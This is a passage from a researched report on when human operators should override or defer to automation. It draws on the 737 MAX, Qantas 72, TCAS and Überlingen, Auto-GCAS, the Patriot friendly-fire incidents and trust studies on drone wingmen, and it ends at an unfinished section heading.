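Accident reports can explain in detail why an override failed, but they are a poor guide to how often overrides fail, because unexpected behaviour may leave little record when the flight ends safely. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew landed, but the defect entry afterwards was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.

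The fault was in a sensor that measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when this angle becomes too large. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, and AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reported that the investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned.

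Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstructed what the crew faced. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. Seconds later, alerts indicated that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The crew had to work out which side was right. A checklist could have helped, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they finished it. Meanwhile they raised the flaps, as crews normally do after takeoff. This armed MCAS, which operated only with the flaps up.

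MCAS then began to push the nose down. On the 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, so a pilot can instinctively halt a runaway autopilot. But the designers intended MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling back, so they made it disable that protection. Pulling back would therefore not stop MCAS, and the pilots could not tell whether MCAS or the autopilot was moving the stabiliser.

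Other overrides did work. A thumb switch on the column interrupted MCAS and raised the nose, but MCAS could then reactivate. Lowering the flaps stopped it from reactivating. The captain briefly did this, apparently without knowing its significance, and the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down. A pair of cutout switches would have disconnected the motor. The captain used the thumb switch to correct the aircraft through 21 activations of MCAS, but never mentioned this aloud. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft went into a dive.

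The crew therefore had minutes rather than seconds, and an override that worked each time the captain used it. But they lacked an explanation that would have led them to a permanent override. Barshi and colleagues suggest that fear and the constant shaking reduced the pilots' capacity to reason. This is plausible, but they had to infer it from the crew's actions and the cockpit recording. The handover is easier to interpret. The first officer may not have known that only the captain's repeated corrections had been keeping the aircraft in the air.

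Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failure activated MCAS. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of the aircraft four months before the crash. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that regulators had required airlines to give pilots specific instructions but not formal training.

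The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. After power returned to the trim motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if that is right, the accident shows that whether an override works can depend on how soon the operator uses it and what else they do at the time. The pilots had been told about the hidden function in written instructions, which gave them no practice in dealing with it.

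Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now also overpower it by pulling back on the control column, which is their first instinct.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings to other systems. According to *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), an interim report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 12:40 and the captain took manual control. Stall warnings sounded, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. A message identified a fault in the part of the unit that measures the aircraft's attitude and movement.

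Two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first nothing happened. An A330's sidestick sends signals to flight computers, which move the control surfaces within built-in limits that normally override the pilot's input. The computers were responding to a false angle-of-attack reading and had commanded the aircraft to pitch down. It reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and, according to interim figures, lost 650 feet.

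Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. In the interim report, the captain, Sullivan, says the aircraft began to respond after the initial delay. In an interview with AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, he describes pulling the stick almost to its limit without effect and then returning it to neutral. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a summary of the final report, may explain both accounts. It found that the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, so the aircraft probably responded because the command ended, rather than because the captain's input had overcome it. No operator could have weighed overriding against deferring in that time.

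The jolt threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The pilots worked through the fault messages and, as part of this, switched one of the flight computers off and on again. Shortly afterwards, a little over two and a half minutes after the jolt, the nose dropped again, less severely, and the captain's input again had no effect at first.

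The crew could have stopped the false values by shutting down the air data unit that was sending them. But the unit had labelled its false angle-of-attack readings as valid, and no fault light identified its air data as the problem. After the second drop, messages scrolled continuously and the crew could not deal with them. Maintenance staff in Sydney could see the faults over a data link but could not explain them either. At their suggestion, the crew turned off one of the flight computers, but this had no apparent effect.

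The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, without waiting for a diagnosis, because they could not be sure the aircraft would not pitch down again and they knew people in the cabin were injured. The captain stopped relying on the faulty display, disconnected the automatic thrust and flew by hand, and they landed about 47 minutes after the second drop. The crew had no way to override the dangerous command, but diverting limited how long they flew with an unexplained fault. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

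A gap in the software let the false readings through. If one angle-of-attack value suddenly departed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single errors, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus issued a bulletin to crews eight days after the accident and later redesigned the software so that false data from one unit could not have the same effect (ATSB, 2011).

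Investigators also found that an air data unit had failed in the same way on two other flights, without upsetting either one. One failure was in December 2008, on another Qantas A330. The other was two years before the accident, in the same unit on the same aircraft as Flight 72.

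## What happens when the rule is that the machine wins?

In the 737 MAX and Qantas accidents, pilots tried to override automation they could not reliably stop. For a few systems, designers and regulators have deliberately made deference the default. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives airline crews instructions that they must normally follow, even if an air traffic controller has told them something else. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. TCAS usually leaves the flying to the crew, so pilots have to act to obey it, whereas they defer to Auto-GCAS by doing nothing.

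### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to estimate how soon each could come dangerously close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep within certain vertical speeds, but never to turn. European rules have required TCAS II, the version that issues RAs, on larger turbine-engined civil aircraft since 2005, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*.

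If both aircraft have TCAS II, their units coordinate advisories by exchanging data, for example a climb for one and a descent for the other. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and each has 20 seconds to move at 1,500 feet a minute, the rate a climb or descend advisory requires. Each can then move 500 feet. If both crews obey, they pass 1,000 feet apart, and if one obeys while the other stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. But if one crew descends as instructed and the other descends against its advisory, they meet at the same altitude.

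Without TCAS on either aircraft, one crew descending on a controller's instruction would have left 500 feet between them. One crew disobeying TCAS can therefore be worse than neither aircraft having it, because the crew that obeys moves into the other's path.

*Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airline association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, asks crews to follow a collision avoidance advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre against it. Crews should start to respond within five seconds. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take priority, and crews may depart from an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Controllers should not try to change the flight path of an aircraft that is responding to an advisory.

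### The Überlingen collision

That rule was less clear in 2002. On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. A controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the 757.

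The 757's crew followed their advisory. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller did not know about either advisory and repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided near Überlingen at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by then. If the 757 had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed well below it. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would also have moved apart. Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one.

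German investigators found that the international regulations and the manuals from manufacturers and operators were incomplete and partly contradictory about TCAS, so it would be too simple to say that the Tupolev's crew broke a well-known rule. A person on the radio was giving the crew an urgent order, and some of their written guidance supported obeying that person. International procedures later made the priority of TCAS explicit.

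Engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse an advisory, for example from descend to climb, if the first one is not working. But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes how version 7.0 failed to reverse an advisory if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they converged. This could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS.

Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not responding correctly and reverses the advisory for the aircraft that is. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. About 36 seconds passed between the first advisories and the collision at Überlingen, so there would have been time for a reversal.

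The same conflict between controller and machine has occurred since. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes an incident over Switzerland in June 2011 in which the crew of a Hahn Air business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The jet passed an Airbus A319 at a distance of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers at the company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS, and investigators could not explain why they had not.

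### How often do crews follow TCAS?

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Advisories are rare. The study's first edition found about one every 6,567 flight hours, according to the summary in *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020). The revised edition analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a crew to begin responding. It could not score 144 of these because the radar messages left out the vertical speeds that the advisories prohibited.

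The study scored the rest in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the advisory required. Method B also accounts for the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began. Under Method B, the pilot has five seconds to react and should then change vertical speed at a steady 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Response to the first advisory | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
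|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not scored separately | not scored separately | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The methods disagree most about opposite responses. For example, an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS issues a level-off advisory. A pilot who reacts exactly as the standard assumes does nothing for five seconds and then reduces the climb rate by about 483 feet a minute every second. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds and levels off just after nine. Method B counts this pilot as following the advisory, but under Method A the aircraft is still going up when it should be level.

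Under Method A, about nine in ten opposite responses at eight seconds were to level-off advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most opposite responses were late ones by aircraft that had been climbing or descending fast. So the figure of a third does not mean that a third of crews deliberately flew the wrong way.

Method B has the reverse weakness. It counts a crew that keeps descending at the same rate after a climb advisory as not responding, so its 1% leaves out some aircraft that were moving in the wrong direction. The figures for following at 12 seconds are a better guide because the methods nearly agree there, but they cover only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds.

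Responses to climb and descend advisories are more worrying. By either method, crews followed at most about a third of them. Under Method B, about a quarter of crews had made no measurable response after eight seconds. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when the advisory came, 24 had not responded. TCAS also strengthened or reversed about 30 first advisories because they were not working, and crews flew more than half of the new ones too weakly or in the wrong direction. These numbers are small, but reversals matter because they protect a crew that follows its advisory when the other crew does not.

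The type of operation mattered somewhat. Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business jet crews 40%. The study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

In close encounters with climb or descend advisories, crews who complied passed farther from the other aircraft on average. One crew that did not follow a climb advisory passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft vertically, though the two may have been some distance apart horizontally. But Method A's comparison for these advisories includes only five compliant crews, and Michalski and Drozdowski say they could not directly establish whether poor compliance reduced safety. In 84% of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, whereas at Überlingen both aircraft received coordinated advisories.

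Radar is also an imperfect way to judge a pilot. The tracking system updates every four seconds and estimates altitude and vertical speed, so the timing of a response is uncertain. Cockpit recordings would be more precise, but airlines rarely share them. Radar data cannot show why a crew did not comply.

### Why pilots disobey

In 2017, EUROCONTROL published a voluntary online survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and answered the follow-up question, 194 (15%) reported at least one that the crew did not or could not follow precisely. From these answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews fail to follow about 11% of advisories.

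That is far below the radar study's figures, partly because the two measure different things. A pilot who levelled off after 12 seconds may remember obeying, while the radar study records a late response. Pilots may also be reluctant to report breaking a rule. But the survey counted "3 or more" advisories as three, which would slightly overstate the share that crews did not follow.

Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following an advisory. The most common, given 59 times, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. They said 20 times that the advisory had ended before they could respond, and mentioned being close to the ground 14 times. They cited a conflicting instruction from a controller only five times and distrust of the system six times. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate. After it excluded those, sight of the traffic accounted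 for 59 of the remaining 81.

A pilot who can see the other aircraft does not necessarily have better information than the machine. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or at only one of several. Even if it is the right one, the pilot cannot see whether its crew is about to change course because of their own advisory. In November 2011, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend despite a climb advisory, and its crew reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other aircraft, a Thomas Cook 757, had correctly begun to descend, and its TCAS then had to reverse the advisory to a climb.

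However, pilots' reliance on sight may not explain most of the poor compliance seen on radar. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed, which fits with pilots relying on their eyes near airports. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found many weak responses at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to see. Above 29,000 feet, Method A rated 20 of 28 responses to climb advisories as too weak. Late reactions or inaccurate flying may account for some of these.

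Nuisance activations probably account for others. About 65% of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off. These typically arise when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS has no information about where the crew intend to level off, so it projects the current path forward and predicts a collision. Often the aircraft would have levelled off safely anyway. According to the study, pilots are commonly believed to delay responding to these advisories until they reach the assigned altitude.

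The delay usually does no harm, which makes the habit easy to keep. But a crew cannot tell at the time whether the other aircraft will also stay at its altitude. FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers called the lack of compliance alarming. The controllers' association also suggested that controllers could prevent some nuisance advisories by not telling pilots to hold a high vertical speed all the way to the assigned altitude.

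### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus has automated both parts of the problem. Its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that slows an aircraft's climb or descent near its target altitude if a traffic advisory appears. This can prevent a resolution advisory.

Another function lets the autopilot fly a resolution advisory, so the aircraft follows the advisory unless the crew intervene. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS displays as safe, and the crew monitor the manoeuvre. They can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand at any time, and they must do so if it fails to reach the required vertical speed.

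An Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This indicates that pilots accept having the autopilot fly the advisory, but it does not measure how much farther apart the aircraft passed. When Airbus published the article in 2021, the function was active on only just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service, though on some others it only needed to be switched on. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study had identified automatic flying of the advisory as the only safeguard available to crews that could reduce the consequences of not following it.

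### Why Auto-GCAS waits

Auto-GCAS was automatic from the start, because many of the pilots it protects cannot respond to a warning. It is designed to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, known as controlled flight into terrain. A fighter pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Auto-GCAS then rolls the F-16's wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

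*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design priorities for the system, in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system's main purpose comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast towards terrain on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

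To avoid nuisance activations, engineers had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery premature. Test pilots flew towards terrain in a range of conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Earlier systems had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests used time.

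*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that Auto-GCAS acts 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The engineers' term "nuisance budget" refers to the period before that moment when pilots no longer consider a recovery a nuisance. Pilots told the researchers that the system did not activate before they would have pulled up themselves.

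Waiting this long makes an activation much more likely to be right. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so if the aircraft is still heading for the ground with 1.5 seconds left, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the danger. A warning system has to sound earlier to give the pilot time to react, so it goes off in many situations that the pilot would have resolved unaided.

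Because the system activates late, little time remains to correct the error if the sensors or the terrain data are slightly wrong. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, so they accepted that the system would miss a few. The Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

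### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The biggest reason the pilots trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued having seen it work in tests, and they liked that the recovery matched the manoeuvre pilots learn in training. Pilots said two arrow-shaped symbols on the head-up display, which move toward each other as an activation approaches, helped them anticipate it.

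The same symbols could encourage risk, because they show how close the aircraft is to the point of recovery and a pilot could use them to fly lower than before. The system works as intended only if pilots keep flying as if it were not there, but Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who believe it will always save them may treat it as a combat tool.

Koltai and colleagues looked at what shaped trust besides the system's performance. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers, and some said this had raised their confidence before they flew with it. Pilots also said that younger colleagues were more willing to accept automation. Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system, so its supporters presented it as a way to improve combat performance as well as safety.

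The two papers appear to draw on the same 15 pilots, so their agreement adds little evidence. Test pilots also know far more about the system than most of its users, and many had worked on it for years. They can explain which features made it acceptable to them, but a squadron pilot who has never seen a demonstration may feel differently.

### When is a fixed rule justified?

Both systems act on a narrow question that measurements can settle, when there is too little time for discussion. A false alarm usually does little harm, while disobeying a correct advisory or stopping a correct recovery may kill people. That imbalance can justify deferring to TCAS even if most of its advisories are nuisances. A rule is also more reliable than case-by-case judgement if the pilot is likely to be unconscious, as with Auto-GCAS, or doesn't know what another crew will do, as with TCAS.

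Some of these conditions failed on the 737 MAX. Its MCAS software also acted automatically in a narrow set of circumstances, but one faulty sensor could trigger it and lead to a crash. Deferring to the machine by default is hard to defend if the machine's error can be as deadly as the danger it is meant to prevent, unless the designers can make that error extremely rare.

Most deviations by a collaborative combat aircraft would not qualify either. A last-second turn to avoid another aircraft might, if engineers had tested that function as thoroughly as TCAS. When the same aircraft cuts a corner of its patrol area, the operator may have minutes to ask why. Software that reliably avoids collisions is not necessarily reliable in other parts of the mission, so a rule to defer should cover a specific function, not the whole machine.

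The rule also needs its exceptions written in advance. TCAS has a short list, which pilots can learn and controllers can plan around. An exception a pilot invents on the spot is more dangerous when other people are relying on the rule. A pilot who wrongly stops an Auto-GCAS recovery mainly endangers the people in that aircraft. A pilot who rejects a TCAS advisory also endangers everyone aboard the other aircraft, whose crew may have followed their own advisory correctly.

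## How have military operators reacted to systems that departed from expectations?

The US Army trained its Patriot air defence crews to trust the system, much as airlines train pilots to follow TCAS. But a false TCAS alarm usually does little harm, while a Patriot battery that fires at the wrong target can kill a friendly crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

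### How a Patriot crew shares the decision

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies each one. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that does nothing defers to the system. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

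Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

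Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that success in that war made the Army complacent. It then trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in showing that the shootings were predictable, but the official inquiries found many of the same weaknesses.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile crew fired on it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, apparently coming straight at them. Their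 equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a coded signal, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The lack of a reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Tornado's IFF system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also couldn't try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented a reply to that code too.

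More importantly, the software had already used the missing reply to classify the Tornado as a missile, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they treated it as confirmation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Because friendly aircraft often failed the IFF check, it could do little to distinguish them from enemy missiles.

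The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and engage early, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

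The crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms either. The software's criteria were very broad because its designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The crew followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command also found no negligence and described the shot as "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

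The base rates also made the classification doubtful. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged. The two mistaken engagements amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of the eleven Patriot engagements. None of the nine genuine targets was an anti-radiation missile, so a track with that label deserved even more doubt.

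### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target with its own seeker and found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier.

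The safeguard had turned a routine order into an order to fire. It worked only if everyone remembered which mode the software was in, and Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know or forgot in the rush. Airline pilots make similar mistakes when they lose track of the mode that determines what a control does.

Accounts conflict over who was at fault. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the official inquiry, says soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify which ones. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. Both sides may be partly right,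 since a crew can break a written procedure by following their unit's habits.

### From one error to the other

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This guarded against another friendly-fire shooting, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Earlier in the war, Patriot units had engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none had caused damage or deaths.

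The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system, improving the exchange of information between air defence units and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Leaving the judgement to people would not have removed the risk, because in a third incident a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

The Army later added oversight to the decision to fire and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that operators still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar errors when events departed from the script.

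Short training may create its own risk. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in nine countries and found automation bias in those who knew a little about AI rather than in those who knew least. A crew that has learned the drills but not the system's weaknesses may be prone to the same bias. But the respondents were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so the survey can't show how common the bias is among trained operators.

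### The YFQ-42A crash

Accidents involving the newest aircraft have so far revealed less about their operators. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed soon after taking off from a company airport in the California desert, at about 1 p.m. according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The crash injured no one but destroyed the aircraft.

The autopilot caused the mishap by getting the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity wrong. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reported that the company had changed the software and resumed flights on 20 May.

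Neither the company's announcement in May nor the Air Force's statement to Defense One describes what the operator did. The operator may have noticed the fault and sent a command, or the aircraft may have hit the ground before anyone could respond. The crash is therefore evidence about the autopilot but not about human judgement. Search's account of the wrong turn on an earlier CCA flight is more useful here because it records what the aircraft did, what Search ordered and why.

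The cause of the crash raises a question about overrides, because the autopilot normally carries out an operator's command to fly a new heading. If it has the wrong figures for the aircraft's balance, it may fly the operator's heading as badly as its own. An operator could then make the right decision and still lose the aircraft. Similarly, pulling back on the controls of the Lion Air 737 MAX did not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down, and the aircraft crashed.

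The Air Force did not extend its doubts to the other CCA design, Anduril's YFQ-44A. An Air Force unit flew several sorties with it in the week that General Atomics paused its flights. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, presented the crash as the result of a deliberate policy of taking more risk in testing to reduce it in operations. That policy depends on learning as much as possible from each accident, including how the operators responded.

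### Does one bad aircraft spoil trust in the others?

A pilot who commands several aircraft at once must decide whether a fault in one is a reason to doubt the rest. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where one unreliable machine lowers a person's trust in the whole group. Earlier studies had found the effect in laboratory tasks, and Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues wanted to know whether it also affected fighter pilots.

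*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which thirteen active and retired fighter pilots sat in a cockpit simulator and each supervised four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in six scenarios. One aircraft made errors in four of the scenarios, and all the aircraft worked perfectly in the other two. The pilots had to watch for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one aircraft to strike a target on the ground.

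The unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the other three, but it did add significantly to their workload. Pilots who trusted an aircraft more reported less workload from it. The researchers also gave some aircraft different names and suggested they had different capabilities, to help pilots tell them apart, but this made no clear difference.

With 13 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of two conditions in a group this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The study was probably somewhat more sensitive because each pilot rated many aircraft. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study.

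Continuing to trust the other aircraft is also not always right. In the simulator they were reliable, so the pilots judged them well. But if four real aircraft run the same software and a bug makes one turn the wrong way, the other three may do the same in the same conditions, and the pilot should trust all four less. If the cause is a damaged sensor on one aircraft, the pilot has no reason to trust the others less. The experiment shows that pilots can judge each aircraft separately, but it does not show whether they can tell when one aircraft's failure should lower their trust in the rest.

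### When the recommendations are wrong

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) varied how often the interface's recommendations were correct. The 28 participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to command four CCAs on missions against enemy air defences.

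Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and involved five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. The system combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each signal, and participants had to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score against the readings from each aircraft. After each decision, they received a message on whether they had been right.

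Each participant flew four missions. The system's recommendations were all correct in one mission and all wrong in another. In a third, the first three were correct and the last two were wrong, and in the fourth, the first three were wrong and the last two were correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with correct recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with wrong ones.

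Scielzo and Lin report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in a measure that the difference between missions explains, after setting aside other factors in the analysis. It was 0.47 for trust, 0.58 for how often people followed recommendations and 0.54 for how accurately they told targets from decoys. These are all very large by the usual standards.

Participants therefore followed the system less when it was wrong, but they did not distinguish right from wrong recommendations well enough. Every signal was either a target or a decoy, so a participant who rejected every wrong recommendation would have classified every signal correctly. Instead, accuracy fell as the recommendations got worse, even though the tablet had the data needed to check them.

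Scielzo and Lin also suggest that first impressions set the level of trust for a mission, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through. If so, a pilot might keep trusting an aircraft that starts well and then develops a fault. But the missions that began well also had more correct recommendations overall, which could explain much of the difference in trust. The sequences for two of the missions also differ between the paper's design table and its text, so the finding needs a better-controlled test.

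The researchers work for CAE USA, a simulator company that also paid for the study. The pilots were on average 17 years older than the other participants, which makes it hard to separate the effects of flying experience from those of age. The pilots also started out more willing to trust technology in general (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5).

### Where operators look, and what they miss

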